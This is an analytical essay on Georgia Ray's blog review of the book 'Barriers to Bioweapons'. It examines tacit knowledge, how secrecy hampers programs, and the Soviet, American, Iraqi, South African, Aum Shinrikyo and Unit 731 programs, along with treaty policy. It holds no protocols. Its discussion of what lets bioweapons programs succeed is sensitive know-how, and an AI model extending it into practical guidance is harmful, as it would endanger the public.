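# Georgia Ray's Review of "Barriers to Bioweapons" by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley

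## What does the book say makes biological weapons hard to build?

Biological weapons use living organisms, or the toxins they produce, to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. Many officials and security experts regard them as a cheap, easy alternative to nuclear weapons. Georgia Ray, a blogger, held roughly that view until she read Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which Cornell University Press published in 2014. She posted *Book review* on Eukaryote Writes Blog in June 2017. The book mostly persuaded her that biological weapons are hard to build, partly because she had once spent five months failing at a routine laboratory technique.

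Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley teaches in the biodefense program at George Mason University. She earned her doctorate in development economics in Paris, speaks Russian, and spent two years as research director of the Kazakhstan office of the James Martin Center, a nonproliferation institute. Her main evidence is interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012. She describes the project as an oral history in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. She and a colleague talked to technicians, production and testing specialists, managers and administrators as well as senior biologists. She also draws on archival work and five case studies. She covers the American and Soviet programs at chapter length, and Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo together. She had already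 set out the core of the argument in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), an article in the journal *International Security*.

The book's conclusions about difficulty apply only to weapons that could cause mass casualties, not to attacks that would hurt a smaller number of people. In a footnote, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defines an effective working weapon as one that "when delivered can produce mass casualty effects." A flask of a dangerous organism does not qualify, and neither does a small-scale poisoning. Jacques Hymans, who studies nuclear proliferation, complained in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a collection of scholars' reviews with her reply, that she had never given a clear test of success. She conceded that the definition belonged in the main text.

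### The nuclear comparison

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes the view that a state or terrorist group needs only the organism, the published science and the equipment to build a biological weapon. On that view, none of these is especially scarce, because all three have ordinary civilian uses, and a determined group that collects them will end up with a weapon. She finds that American intelligence officials were saying this by the mid-1980s, and that officials of both parties then repeated it until nearly everyone took it for fact. Few people had the standing to contradict them, because the United States ended its program in 1969 and the Soviet one wound up in the early 1990s. Biology has no equivalent of the people still employed at nuclear laboratories who can say that a proposed shortcut won't work.

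Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts overestimate the threat in large part because of habits of thought they carried over from nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, specialized and expensive plants to produce, and a state that cannot get the material cannot get the bomb. With biological weapons, she argues, the difficulty comes later, in using the material, so analysts who look for an obstacle to getting it wrongly conclude that there is no obstacle at all. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, picks out the terms she uses for this. In the formative stage, a program acquires organisms and technology. In the sustenance phase, it has to produce the agent in quantity and weaponize it, which means turning a laboratory organism into a weapon that functions reliably. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that an intelligence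 agency that measures progress by counting purchases is watching the formative stage and will therefore overestimate the threat.

Hymans read Ben Ouagrham-Gormley as showing that biological weapons are in some respects harder to make than nuclear ones. She denied having said so and said the two present different challenges. She thinks nuclear weapons also require special expertise. In the Hear This Idea interview, she cites research from the 1990s which found that turning a civilian physicist into a nuclear weapons physicist takes five to ten years. By her count, a nuclear program faces two barriers, material and knowledge, while a biological program faces only the knowledge barrier, so her case depends on how large that barrier is.

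Former weapons scientists sometimes underestimated the difficulty at first. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian veteran whether terrorists could produce an anthrax weapon, and he said that of course they could, it was easy. She then asked him to walk her through the process from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, or another specialist they would have to recruit, and he finished by guessing that it was not so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. These conversations help explain why the belief that bioweapons are easy to build survives even among experts, who forget how much they had to learn. They are weaker evidence of the difficulty itself, because her questions led the men toward the complications.

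### From living organisms to knowledge that stays put

Her explanation starts with the raw material. Unlike uranium and plutonium, which have predictable physical properties, organisms evolve and react to how people handle them and to their surroundings, including conditions a laboratory may not think to record. Nobody can predict exactly how a given organism will behave at every step, so the work proceeds by trial and error.

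Trial and error produces two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be written down and copied, in forms such as papers, protocols and designs. Tacit knowledge is skill that a person learns through practice or by working beside someone experienced, and it can't be fully written down. For example, biologists say that cells "look happy," but a newcomer won't get much from that phrase until someone has shown her many examples of both happy and unhappy cells. Some tacit knowledge could be put into words if anyone noticed it. The rest couldn't, either because it is too complex or because the person who has it doesn't realize they are doing anything special. In both cases, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, the learner needs direct contact with the person who has the knowledge.

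Philip Egert, another contributor to the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, cites the 2011–2012 controversy over H5N1 bird flu, when officials worried that terrorists might copy an experiment from a journal. The team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four more carrying it out, and their article was eight pages long. It would give a reader the explicit knowledge but very little of what the team learned over those fourteen years.

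Scholars disagree about whether biology requires more tacit knowledge than other fields. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a paper on synthetic biology and security, reports a study of Aum Shinrikyo which suggested that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones, and that a chemist might be able to work from documents. The same paper cites the sociologist Harry Collins for the opposite view, that people need tacit knowledge even to use a bread machine with a manual. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws heavily on Collins, but she can accept that all work requires tacit knowledge and still argue that working with living material requires more.

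Building a biological weapon is also too big a job for one person. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the term "communal knowledge" for what a team knows together but no single member knows in full. Hiring one veteran of a program therefore brings in only a fraction of that knowledge. Much of the knowledge is also local, because reagents and equipment differ slightly between places and some materials vary with the season. A scientist who moves to a new site may fail to repeat her own experiment there.

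All this makes knowledge slow to pass on. People learn new skills best when they share a background with the teacher, trust them and see them often, including by chance. Ray was struck by a study Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School published better and more frequently cited articles when they worked in the same building as their co-authors.

Knowledge also decays when nobody uses it. In the book's best example, which Ray retells on Eukaryote Writes Blog, the US Department of Energy needed to replace parts in its nuclear warheads in the late 1990s and discovered that it no longer knew how to make a particular foam. The documents were inadequate and the people who had made it had retired. Inventing a substitute took nine years and $70 million. The example is so effective because even a rich, legal organization with an unbroken history and an archive lost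 the knowledge. But it concerns a manufactured material, so it cannot show how quickly biological skills fade.

Finally, the sequence of work makes biological weapons hard to build. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes five broad stages: research, development of a production process, production, testing and weaponization. Different specialists do each one, from microbiologists to engineers and statisticians. A problem at a late stage sends people back to an earlier one, and colleagues with different training, and often no common technical vocabulary, have to solve it together. Changes of scale cause particular trouble, because a method that worked for a small quantity may not work for a larger one. So a program needs its people to be close to one another and free to move between divisions, with managers who can combine their work. The book sorts the influences on success into two groups. Endogenous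 variables are inside the program: how it divides the work, how managers behave, and whether staff trust each other. Exogenous variables come from outside: political priority and interference, money, location, and foreign help, which may not arrive when the program can use it.

### What secrecy and fear do to a program

Most of these conditions are hard to meet in any weapons project, and harder in a covert program, which must hide from inspectors, police or other states. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing and holding biological weapons, so every program in a member state has had to be covert since the treaty came into force in 1975. The treaty has no formal verification system.

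Ray's review lists the harms of secrecy and of authoritarian leadership separately. To keep the program secret, planners keep sites small and far apart. Scientists cannot discuss their work with colleagues in other divisions, let alone with foreigners, so they miss out on informal conversations. Each facility tries to supply itself, which causes delays. When staff expect inspectors or police, they destroy results or move the laboratory, and they lose unrecorded adjustments and the local conditions in which the work had succeeded. Secrecy also keeps senior officials from looking closely, so they have to take a manager's word for what he has achieved, and he can divert the money. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says this happened in South Africa, where the program's director used his freedom from oversight for personal gain.

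Authoritarian management does harm mainly by making information unreliable and keeping it from reaching leaders. Leaders give orders without regard for what is scientifically possible. They punish failure, so researchers make up results, and supervisors pass these on or add their own, knowing their superiors won't understand the work well enough to notice. Researchers' suggestions don't reach leaders. Leaders also promote people for political loyalty, which puts less competent people in charge of more competent ones, and rivalries and low morale destroy any remaining willingness to cooperate. When it is dangerous to admit that an experiment failed, researchers can't learn by trial and error, however much equipment they have.

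The two problems usually occur together, which makes it difficult to say how much each contributes, but some evidence separates them. Nolan (2016), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, notes that the early American program was overly classified and ran into troubles like those of the Soviet program, even though the United States was not a dictatorship. Soviet scientists worked in sealed compartments, watched by the KGB, the state security service, and some carried out orders that they knew would fail. Nolan's most telling observation about the Soviet program may be that the scientists' success rate went up when the government relaxed the rules and let them talk to one another. This is close to a natural experiment, since the country and the political system stayed the same. But the government relaxed the rules when it particularly wanted an innovation or more output,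 and it was probably also giving the work extra attention at those times, which may explain some of the improvement.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not try to rank the causes. In her reply to the roundtable reviewers, she says the factors interact, so their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers, wanted a table comparing all five programs on every variable, so that readers could start to see which conditions are necessary for success. She thought this was a good idea but worried that it would oversimplify. She may be right, but her framework is loose without such a comparison. With five cases and a longer list of interacting causes, an analyst can nearly always find some combination that explains a past failure, but will have more trouble predicting the next one.

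### Novices, sub-experts and experts

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley advises people who assess threats to start with the expertise of those doing the work, which she divides into three levels. A novice has a general education in the discipline but no specific practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo, she says, staffed its program with novices. A sub-expert has a specialty, such as virology or bacteriology, and advanced theoretical knowledge, but has never worked on weapons. Most of the Iraqi and South African scientists were sub-experts. An expert has both theoretical knowledge and practical experience in a directly relevant field, and only the American and Soviet programs had experts. The level determines how fast someone learns and how much they can benefit from outside help or new equipment.

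The middle category matters most to her argument because it includes the accomplished civilian scientists who, on the "easy" view, could readily build weapons. When the Soviet Union set up the Vector virology center in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from nearby Novosibirsk, under a director well known for his work on smallpox. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists from another Soviet facility teaching them. The Americans had no predecessors to learn from. Veterans of the American program told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough about their agents, even though the program could call on scientists from Harvard, MIT and Cornell.

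Skill with one organism carries over only partly to another, so an expert who changes organisms may have to learn the new one as a sub-expert or novice would. Groups that fail with one agent tend to switch to another, hoping it will be easier, but she thinks they lose most of what they learned from the first.

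## How far did the book change Ray's mind?

In April 2017, two months before the review, Ray wrote a post about how badly prepared the United States was for a biological attack. Attacks were rare and most countries had apparently dismantled their programs, but she put this down to luck. In a passage she quotes in her review on Eukaryote Writes Blog, she wrote that the world was in "an unusually fortunate place" and that the threat was "deep and getting deeper." Most of the post summarized the views of the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of experts on US policy. Ray repeated the panel's view that weapons were taking less time and fewer resources to create, and that terrorists, small states, domestic militias or lone individuals might make them.

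By June, Ray attributed the rarity of bioweapons attacks to the difficulty of making the weapons rather than to luck. If that is right, attacks should stay rare for about as long as the weapons are hard to make, whereas if luck were the reason, people should expect attacks to become more common.

### Five months of tissue culture

Ray begins the review with her own failed attempt at an experiment. In college she planned an experiment on tissue culture (cells grown outside the body). She first had to get the cells growing, which laboratories everywhere do daily. She had equipment, a little money, frozen cells and the internet. But she, the student helping her and her professor had never done it before, and the one technician who had was away for the summer. A student who did tissue culture professionally helped once a week. After five months the cells were growing more and more slowly, the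 frozen stock was running out, and she had not managed to use any of the cells in an experiment. She could not tell whether the problem was the cells, the temperature, the timing, contamination or something else, so she gave up and went back to another lab.

Ray's failure at tissue culture is a counterexample to the "easy" view that materials and written instructions are enough, since she had both, plus some expert help, and still failed at a standard technique. Her story doesn't help estimate how often people fail, because students who learn tissue culture without trouble have no failure to report. Ray could also give up, while a government program or a committed group might keep trying. She never found out what went wrong, so she may have had bad cells, which would be a problem of materials. She blames a lack of tacit knowledge, and she is probably right, because someone with experience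 would have had a much better chance of finding the fault.

The story mainly explains why the book convinced Ray. She remembered the cells whenever she was tempted to think "Oh come on, it can't be that hard."

### The warhead material

Ray's other main example, the Department of Energy's nine-year, $70 million effort to invent a substitute for a lost warhead foam, comes from the book and needs correcting.

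Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, call the material Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) confirms that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for warheads, had kept few records from the 1980s and had lost almost all the staff who knew the process. It had also dismantled the production buildings, apart from a small pilot plant, and had to build a new facility. According to GAO, the agency spent $69 million on problems with producing Fogbank itself, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. The auditors also blame management, because the agency had identified the risk in 2000 and drawn up a plan to deal with it but did not carry the plan out effectively.

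The NNSA denies that it ever forgot the recipe and says it developed an alternative only as a precaution. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) includes the agency's full reply. The agency had been making the original material again since spring 2008. It was under criticism and so had good reason to deny forgetting anything, but it does admit that the retirements made the job harder.

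So the department got the original process working again and did not have to replace Fogbank. The episode still supports the book's claim that documents and money cannot quickly make up for experienced people. The management failures fit the book too, although they make it hard to say how much of the cost came from missing know-how. The example gives less support to the idea that a lost skill stays lost, because a rich government that wanted this one back had it within about eight years of starting the refurbishment program.

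### What she conceded

The book left Ray "overall fairly convinced" that biological weapons programs are complicated and difficult, that getting hold of a dangerous agent is the least of a program's problems, and that small actors are unlikely to succeed "now." She limits the last claim to the present because she disagrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about how biotechnology will affect the barrier to bioweapons in the future.

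Ray also admits that she had not fact-checked the chapters on the five past programs and was only "tempted to buy" their conclusions. This is a large reservation, since those chapters contain most of the evidence that weapons programs fail for the reasons Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives. Ray could compare the chapters on tacit knowledge with her own laboratory experience, but she had nothing similar for the history.

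Ray's change of mind is clearest in an argument she withdrew. She used to say that biodefense was critical because "the smallpox genome is online and you can just download it." She still doesn't find this reassuring, but she no longer thinks it means an immediate global catastrophe. She points out that the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to weaponize smallpox, and it wasn't easy. To illustrate the difficulty, she asks readers what they would do next if they were evil and had just been handed a sample, and whether they would start a tissue culture.

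The Soviet example is less comforting than she makes it sound, because smallpox was difficult to produce but still within a superpower's reach. In the introduction to her roundtable with colleagues, Lynn Eden cites a newspaper report that the Soviet Union produced smallpox and plague by the ton.

A reader posting as alexeiturchin raised another objection in the comments on Eukaryote Writes Blog, arguing that an attacker who is willing to die can spread a contagious disease without any weapon. Ray replied that she doubted one infected person could cause millions of deaths, because medicine has progressed and countries can coordinate to slow a pandemic. She added that she was "not especially confident" about this, or about what the risk looks like overall. The objection limits her retraction, because much of the book is about the difficulty of keeping fragile organisms alive through production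 and delivery, and some of that difficulty matters less for a disease that passes from person to person.

### Does the treaty work by forcing programs to hide?

One of the two policy lessons Ray took from the book is about the Biological Weapons Convention. Critics call the treaty toothless because it has no provisions for enforcement. Ray answers that if secrecy damages research as badly as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says, a treaty that makes every program hide is useful even without enforcement. She sees evidence of this in the field's decline. The Soviet program was shrinking by the late 1980s and ended in 1992, most people who worked on weapons before 1975 have retired, and new experts are very rare. A state that wanted these weapons today would have to start from scratch, and Ray concludes that the whole field has gone backward by decades.

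Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes much the same case in her reply to the reviewers in Eden and colleagues. She acknowledges that most analysts think driving programs underground is bad because hidden programs are harder to detect. She agrees that they are, but thinks the damage to their science outweighs this.

The Soviet Union is the obvious difficulty for this argument, because it signed the treaty in 1972 and then expanded its program enormously. Ray mentions in the review that the program continued in secret, but she leaves out its growth and describes only its decline. She corrected this in *The Germy Paradox* (2019), a series of posts on state programs, where she writes that the Soviet Union created the largest biological weapons program of all time after signing.

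Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that the program grew, but asks why, after this "vast expansion," it spent its last twenty years failing to produce weapons based on genetically engineered organisms. She argues that secrecy combined with fragmentation, political interference and a weak economy to produce bad science. But engineered organisms were also a more ambitious goal than the natural ones Soviet scientists had already weaponized, so the failure to weaponize them can't show how much harm secrecy did. The program was also dangerous without them, since it was making anthrax bacteria by the hundreds of tons. The Soviet case supports a smaller claim than Ray's, that hiding a program makes it more expensive and probably less inventive but didn't stop a superpower that was willing to pay for it.

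The dates weaken Ray's point about retirement. The Soviet program ran for seventeen years after the treaty came into force, so someone who joined it at twenty-five in 1990 was only fifty-two when Ray wrote her review. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worried about these people. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid for research jobs so that former weapons scientists would not sell their skills to other states or to terrorists. She complains that most of these projects kept the scientists at their old institutes, often with their old colleagues and many of the same organisms. The money therefore helped preserve the skills and communal knowledge she wanted to see fade.

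The reader alexeiturchin also objected to the idea that the knowledge would die out with the people who had it. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, the secret of training neural networks would have been lost, because everyone who worked on the perceptron (an early neural network) in 1975 has retired. The comparison is a little unfair to Ray, because neural network researchers could publish and teach openly, and weapons scientists can't. Still, civilian biology keeps training new people whom a new program could recruit, though they would need years to learn weapons work, as the virologists at Vector did even with experienced teachers. "Set back by decades" may be about right for a state with few biologists and no help, but it looks too optimistic for a rich state with a large biotechnology industry.

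Ray and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley both want the treaty to have inspections. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's unusual reason is that inspections disrupt a weapons program. Each interruption makes the program lose some of its unrecorded know-how, and after a long one the staff may never recover it. She accepts that the measures negotiators discussed in 2001 would not have caught a violator in the act.

This follows from what the book says about tacit knowledge, and it is a better argument for inspections than a promise to find every hidden laboratory. But she says little about one drawback, which is that inspectors would also interrupt honest laboratories, where civilian work with living organisms is just as easy to disturb. The idea is also untested. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has kept arguing for changes. In April 2025, George Mason University reported that she had been invited to speak at a conference for the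 treaty's fiftieth anniversary and that she considers the treaty "not perfect."

### Does alarm attract programs?

Ray's other policy lesson is that governments should stop describing biological weapons as cheap, easy and dangerous. She now thinks this description is false, and she also thinks it encourages people to try. She had repeated a similar description in her own April post.

Her two examples are al-Qaeda and a Japanese military unit she calls the "451 Unit," presumably Unit 731, which attacked Chinese cities with biological weapons. She writes that both started programs because they learned that their enemies were afraid they would. She offers no evidence for the Japanese case. The evidence on al-Qaeda is better. In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, Philip Egert repeats the book's quotation from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who said of these weapons that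 "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from easily available materials.

Few statements of motive are more direct, but this is one man's account, and it explains why al-Qaeda became interested, not how far it got. It also leaves out every group that heard the same warnings and did nothing. Egert suspects that modern terrorist organizations will usually prefer cheap conventional attacks, which work sooner and more reliably. If he is right, alarm may draw groups' attention to bioweapons much more often than it leads them to start a serious program.

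Ray also includes an anecdote that points the other way. After Aum Shinrikyo's biological program failed, its leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American assessments of the threat were "designed to mislead terrorist groups into pursuing such weapons." Ray allows that he may be partly right, but she strongly suspects that any such effect was accidental and says nobody should rely on it. Asahara had just failed and had an obvious motive for blaming someone else, so his remark is weak evidence that the American warnings were a trick, or that they first interested him in biology.

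Alexander Montgomery makes a serious version of Asahara's point in the same roundtable. If these weapons are so difficult, he asks, why not let hostile groups waste their time on them? He adds that their attempts would give intelligence agencies useful warning. He compares this to the late 1970s, when American officials let Iran buy lasers that it might use to enrich uranium, because they had concluded the method wouldn't work.

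Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees. She argues that the weapons are illegal, and that they are difficult to make but possible, as the American and Soviet programs proved. She adds that American intelligence has a poor record of judging which programs are getting close to a working weapon. Worst of all, a group left alone gets the stability and continuity it needs to learn.

Ray makes the stronger case here, but her reply makes the argument about alarm harder to sustain. Alarm does serious harm only if some of the people it attracts could succeed, and the more convincing the book is about how hard the weapons are to make, the less likely that seems. The argument requires the weapons to be hard enough to make that the warnings are false, but feasible enough that the warnings are dangerous. Both can be true if success is unlikely but would be terrible. It would then be accurate to tell legislatures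 that biological weapons are very hard to make but still worth guarding against, though this is a less dramatic argument for biodefense funding.

### Back to school

Ray later moved to the Washington area and took a master's degree in biodefense at George Mason University, where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley teaches. In *Eukaryote Skips Town*, a post about leaving Washington, she credits her entry into biosecurity to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, rather than to the book. She had hoped for a career in policy but mostly found contract work in research and writing, some of it on biosecurity.

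Ray lists the review among her favorite pieces in *Getting started*, her blog's page for new readers. In 2019, she wrote a short introduction to the 2017 review and used it as the first part of the section on skills in *The Germy Paradox*. By then she called the difficulty of making bioweapons "one very good answer" to why states have used them so little, alongside a possible taboo and the influence of nuclear weapons.

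## Do past weapons programs bear out what Ray took from the book?

Ray largely took the book's history on trust, so other accounts are a useful check. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares five programs, and by her figures none achieved as much as its length and budget would suggest.

| Program | Length | Cost | Result, according to the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | about 60 years | $35 billion | Several natural agents in a variety of bombs; engineered organisms never got past exploratory work |
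| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs with half a dozen agents; no missiles |
| Iraq | 20 years | over $80 million in the last five years alone | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their own contents |
| South Africa | 12 years | over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | about $10 million | Nothing usable; failure at every stage |

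The cost figures are rough, because the Soviet one is an estimate and the Iraqi one leaves out the first fifteen years. Still, the two programs that lasted longest and spent the most are also the only two she thinks ended up with working weapons. This fits her view that expertise matters most but can't prove it, because the same two countries had the experts, the money and the time.

### Did the United States have a working weapon?

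The most important mistake in Ray's review, published on Eukaryote Writes Blog, is her claim that the American program "still failed to produce a working weapon after 27 years." According to the book, the program produced a small arsenal. Okutani (2007), a doctoral dissertation based on archival documents, also finds that the program led to the development and stockpiling of weapons. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States Biological Overview* describes weapons against people and crops as well as toxin weapons. Ray got this right two years later in *The Germy Paradox*, where her table shows that the United States created and stockpiled multiple weapons, and she counts twelve finished ones in the text.

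Ray's mistake is understandable, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley subtitles her American chapter "scientific progress, operational failure" and argues that the weapons mostly weren't what the military wanted. Ray seems to have taken this to mean that the program produced no weapons.

The strength of the book's thesis depends on what counts as failure. In her reply to the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies her mass-casualty test and concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union passed, despite their militaries' dissatisfaction, and that the other three failed. By that test, biological weapons are very hard to build, but a superpower can do it. If success means a weapon that generals want, or one that justifies its cost, then all five programs failed, and it starts to look as if nobody can do it. Ray's sentence suggests that nobody can, but the evidence supports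 only the conclusion that building them is very hard and within a superpower's reach.

Jacques Hymans raises a more worrying problem in the same roundtable. A battlefield weapon has to hit its target, work predictably and spare friendly troops, but a weapon meant only to kill many people doesn't. A military's rejection of a weapon is therefore weak evidence of how deadly it is. His example is the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk, where anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility. He thinks the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that this was an accident, that the anthrax was still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Her answer is consistent with her definition of a weapon, but it doesn't address his point that a program can endanger a city before it has a weapon by that definition.

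Small attacks fall outside the definition, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley declined Philip Egert's suggestion to add the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon that spread salmonella in 1984. Adalja lists other cases a critic might raise, including the anthrax letters of 2001 and a two-year US government project that made a harmless substitute for anthrax from ordinary commercial materials. He accepts that these are real dangers but thinks they aren't relevant to a book about large-scale weapons. That is fair to the book, but it means the book is not a reason to dismiss small attacks.

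### What held each program back?

Aum Shinrikyo fits the thesis best. Its biological staff were novices, and their work suffered further when the cult moved it from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Egert cites the move as a loss of tacit knowledge. Bad leadership and secrecy can't be the whole reason the cult failed at biology, because it released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995 under the same leader and with the same need for secrecy. It may have had better chemists than biologists, but that would also be a difference in expertise.

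Ray's conclusion that small actors are unlikely to succeed relies heavily on one group, Aum. Aum's failure seems to strengthen the conclusion in one way, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that it had more money and stability than most terrorist groups. Egert adds that such groups would need a reliable electricity supply for years. She agrees, but notes that Soviet facilities had power shortages too. But the failure of novices is weak evidence of what a small group of trained biologists could do, and the book has no case of that kind.

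Iraq had poor expertise and organization. Its program employed only about a hundred people, and the regime replaced competent scientists with loyal ones. In her Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes specialists whose fields, such as cancer research, had little to do with the agents they were supposed to work on. But Iraq also lost a war in 1991 and then faced UN inspections, so it is impossible to say what the program would have achieved undisturbed. Ray's 2019 table lists Iraq among the countries that created and stockpiled weapons because she counts the bombs that existed, whether or not they would have worked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says Iraq never had a working weapon.

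South Africa is the least convincing failure. Hymans argues that the government mainly assigned the program to develop assassination weapons, that it did so, and that death squads used them extensively. If the government had wanted something grander, he says, it would have set up a different program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses the mismanagement, citing the director who enriched himself and a dentist who ran one of the facilities because the director trusted him. But the program could have been badly run and still have given the government most of what it asked for. In that case, it isn't evidence that bad management prevents a mass-casualty weapon, because nobody had seriously tried to make one. Hymans may understate the program's ambitions, though, since it also planned anthrax weapons, according to Ray's series.

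Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the Soviet program as organized in almost exactly the wrong way, and Hymans asks how it then accomplished anything at all. He suggests that the program's size and fragmentation let its scientists hide from Moscow, an option the Iraqis didn't have under Saddam Hussein.

She rejects Hymans's argument. Stalin and his favorite biologist, Trofim Lysenko, got rid of many competent scientists, and later the KGB, the Communist Party and the state-controlled trade unions had representatives in every facility. She also says that South Africa's scientists had complete freedom from political and military control, and it didn't help. She credits the Soviet successes partly to the country's earlier research and partly to a few facility directors and politicians who worked around the system. This is a good answer to Hymans, but it makes her theory less useful for prediction,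 because if a few able directors can overcome terrible organization, an analyst can't safely assume that a badly organized program will fail.

Her best evidence about the Soviet Union is that by the 1960s its program had achieved only about as much as the American one, despite starting twenty years earlier. Ray makes a similar comparison in her 2019 series, where she calls the two programs about equally competent and says the American one had a tenth of the Soviet funding, though by the book's figures it had a fiftieth.

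The Soviet failure with engineered organisms is harder to interpret. Alexander Montgomery, another roundtable reviewer, points out that the whole program was too dysfunctional to be a good test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own explanation, that the way the program was run produced bad science, strengthens his objection because it leaves open what a better-run program could have done.

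The United States fits awkwardly with a theory about knowledge. Biosecurity scientist Kavita Berger reviewed the book in the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015). By her summary, the book describes a US program whose scientists could talk to colleagues in other military laboratories, allied countries, universities and companies. The program had most of what the book recommends, but it produced a small arsenal that the military didn't much want.

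Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is mainly political and administrative. About a dozen agencies shared responsibility for the program, funding rose and fell with each war, and the scientists had little contact with the military. The chapter headings of a declassified U.S. Army history (1977) show a similar pattern of expansion during the Korean War, reorganization after it, and adaptation to counterinsurgency during Vietnam. She also says the program lacked anyone like Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, to keep political leaders informed and maintain funding.

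Her framework allows for all this, because political priority is one of her exogenous variables. But low priority is a different kind of barrier from missing know-how. A government that doesn't much want a weapon will build few, even if they are easy to make. The small size of the arsenal is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than the American veterans' estimate that they needed two decades to understand their agents.

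### How the American program ended

President Nixon abolished the US program on November 25, 1969, after a policy review, according to NTI. Ray says it closed when the United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty didn't exist in 1969, and the United States ratified it only in 1975. Lynn Eden makes nearly the same mistake in her introduction to the roundtable, where she says that signing the treaty ended the program. Ray's 2019 table still links the program's end to ratification.

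The correct order matters because Nixon's reasons differed from those the book might lead a reader to expect. Cross (2021) traces the decision to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who couldn't see why a country with nuclear weapons would want to develop a form of warfare so cheap that almost anyone could launch a deadly attack. Meselson ran into his former colleague Henry Kissinger, by then Nixon's adviser, at Boston's airport. Kissinger took Meselson's reports to Nixon, and they convinced him. If this account is right, the belief that biological weapons could become cheap and easy, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book argues against, helped end the American program. Meselson probably wasn't the only influence on the decision, but a president's choice to end the program is poor evidence that it had reached its technical limits.

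Ray also quotes the book as saying that the American program was "secret but legal, as it operated under the signature of" the convention. That can't be right, since the program ended before the convention existed. According to the Arms Control Association review, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the program was open because it predated the treaty's restrictions on biological weapons. Ray probably miscopied "before" or "prior to" as "under," although the misprint may be in the book itself. The corrected version also fits Ray's argument about the treaty better.

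### The program the book leaves out

Ray noticed that the book omits the deadliest program, Japan's Unit 731, which experimented on Chinese civilians and attacked Chinese cities with plague and other diseases. She says the unit ran from 1932 to 1935, but 1935 must be a slip for 1945, because she also says it ended when Japan surrendered in the Second World War. She says the Geneva Conventions prohibited the program, but the relevant agreement is the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It banned the use of these weapons but not their development.

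Ray puts the death toll at between 200,000 and 600,000 and gives no source. Any such total is uncertain, as the wide range shows, because it depends on how many deaths from wartime epidemics a historian attributes to the attacks. She calls them the largest modern biological attack "unless I'm very wrong," though they were a series of attacks over several years. Even a tenth of her lower figure would be far more people than any of the book's five programs killed with biological weapons.

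This looks like a serious counterexample. A military program under an authoritarian government, using the biology of the 1930s and 1940s, killed enough people to meet the book's definition of a working weapon. Ray suggests several reasons for the high death toll. The unit had government approval, plenty of resources, stable leadership and a main site. It constantly tested its weapons on enemy civilians, which added to the deaths, and it didn't wait for perfect weapons or worry much about secrecy.

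Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says a program needs stable leadership, political support and a main site, and Unit 731 supports her on all three. The rest of Ray's list fits her argument less easily, because it suggests that a government that accepts crude weapons and doesn't care whom they kill can skip much of the work that took the Americans and Soviets so long. Unit 731 is a historical example of Hymans's point about battlefield weapons. The death toll depends as much on willingness to use a weapon as on its quality, since the Americans and Soviets had far more advanced weapons and never used them in war. Ray says she hadn't looked into the case much. Comparing the five programs with Unit 731 would have tested the book better than any of the five alone.

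### If they are so cheap and deadly, where are they?

Ray returned to the history in *The Germy Paradox*, whose first three posts appeared in September 2019, after her first year of graduate school. The title plays on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Ray asks why there has been so little sign of biological weapons if they are as cheap and deadly as people fear.

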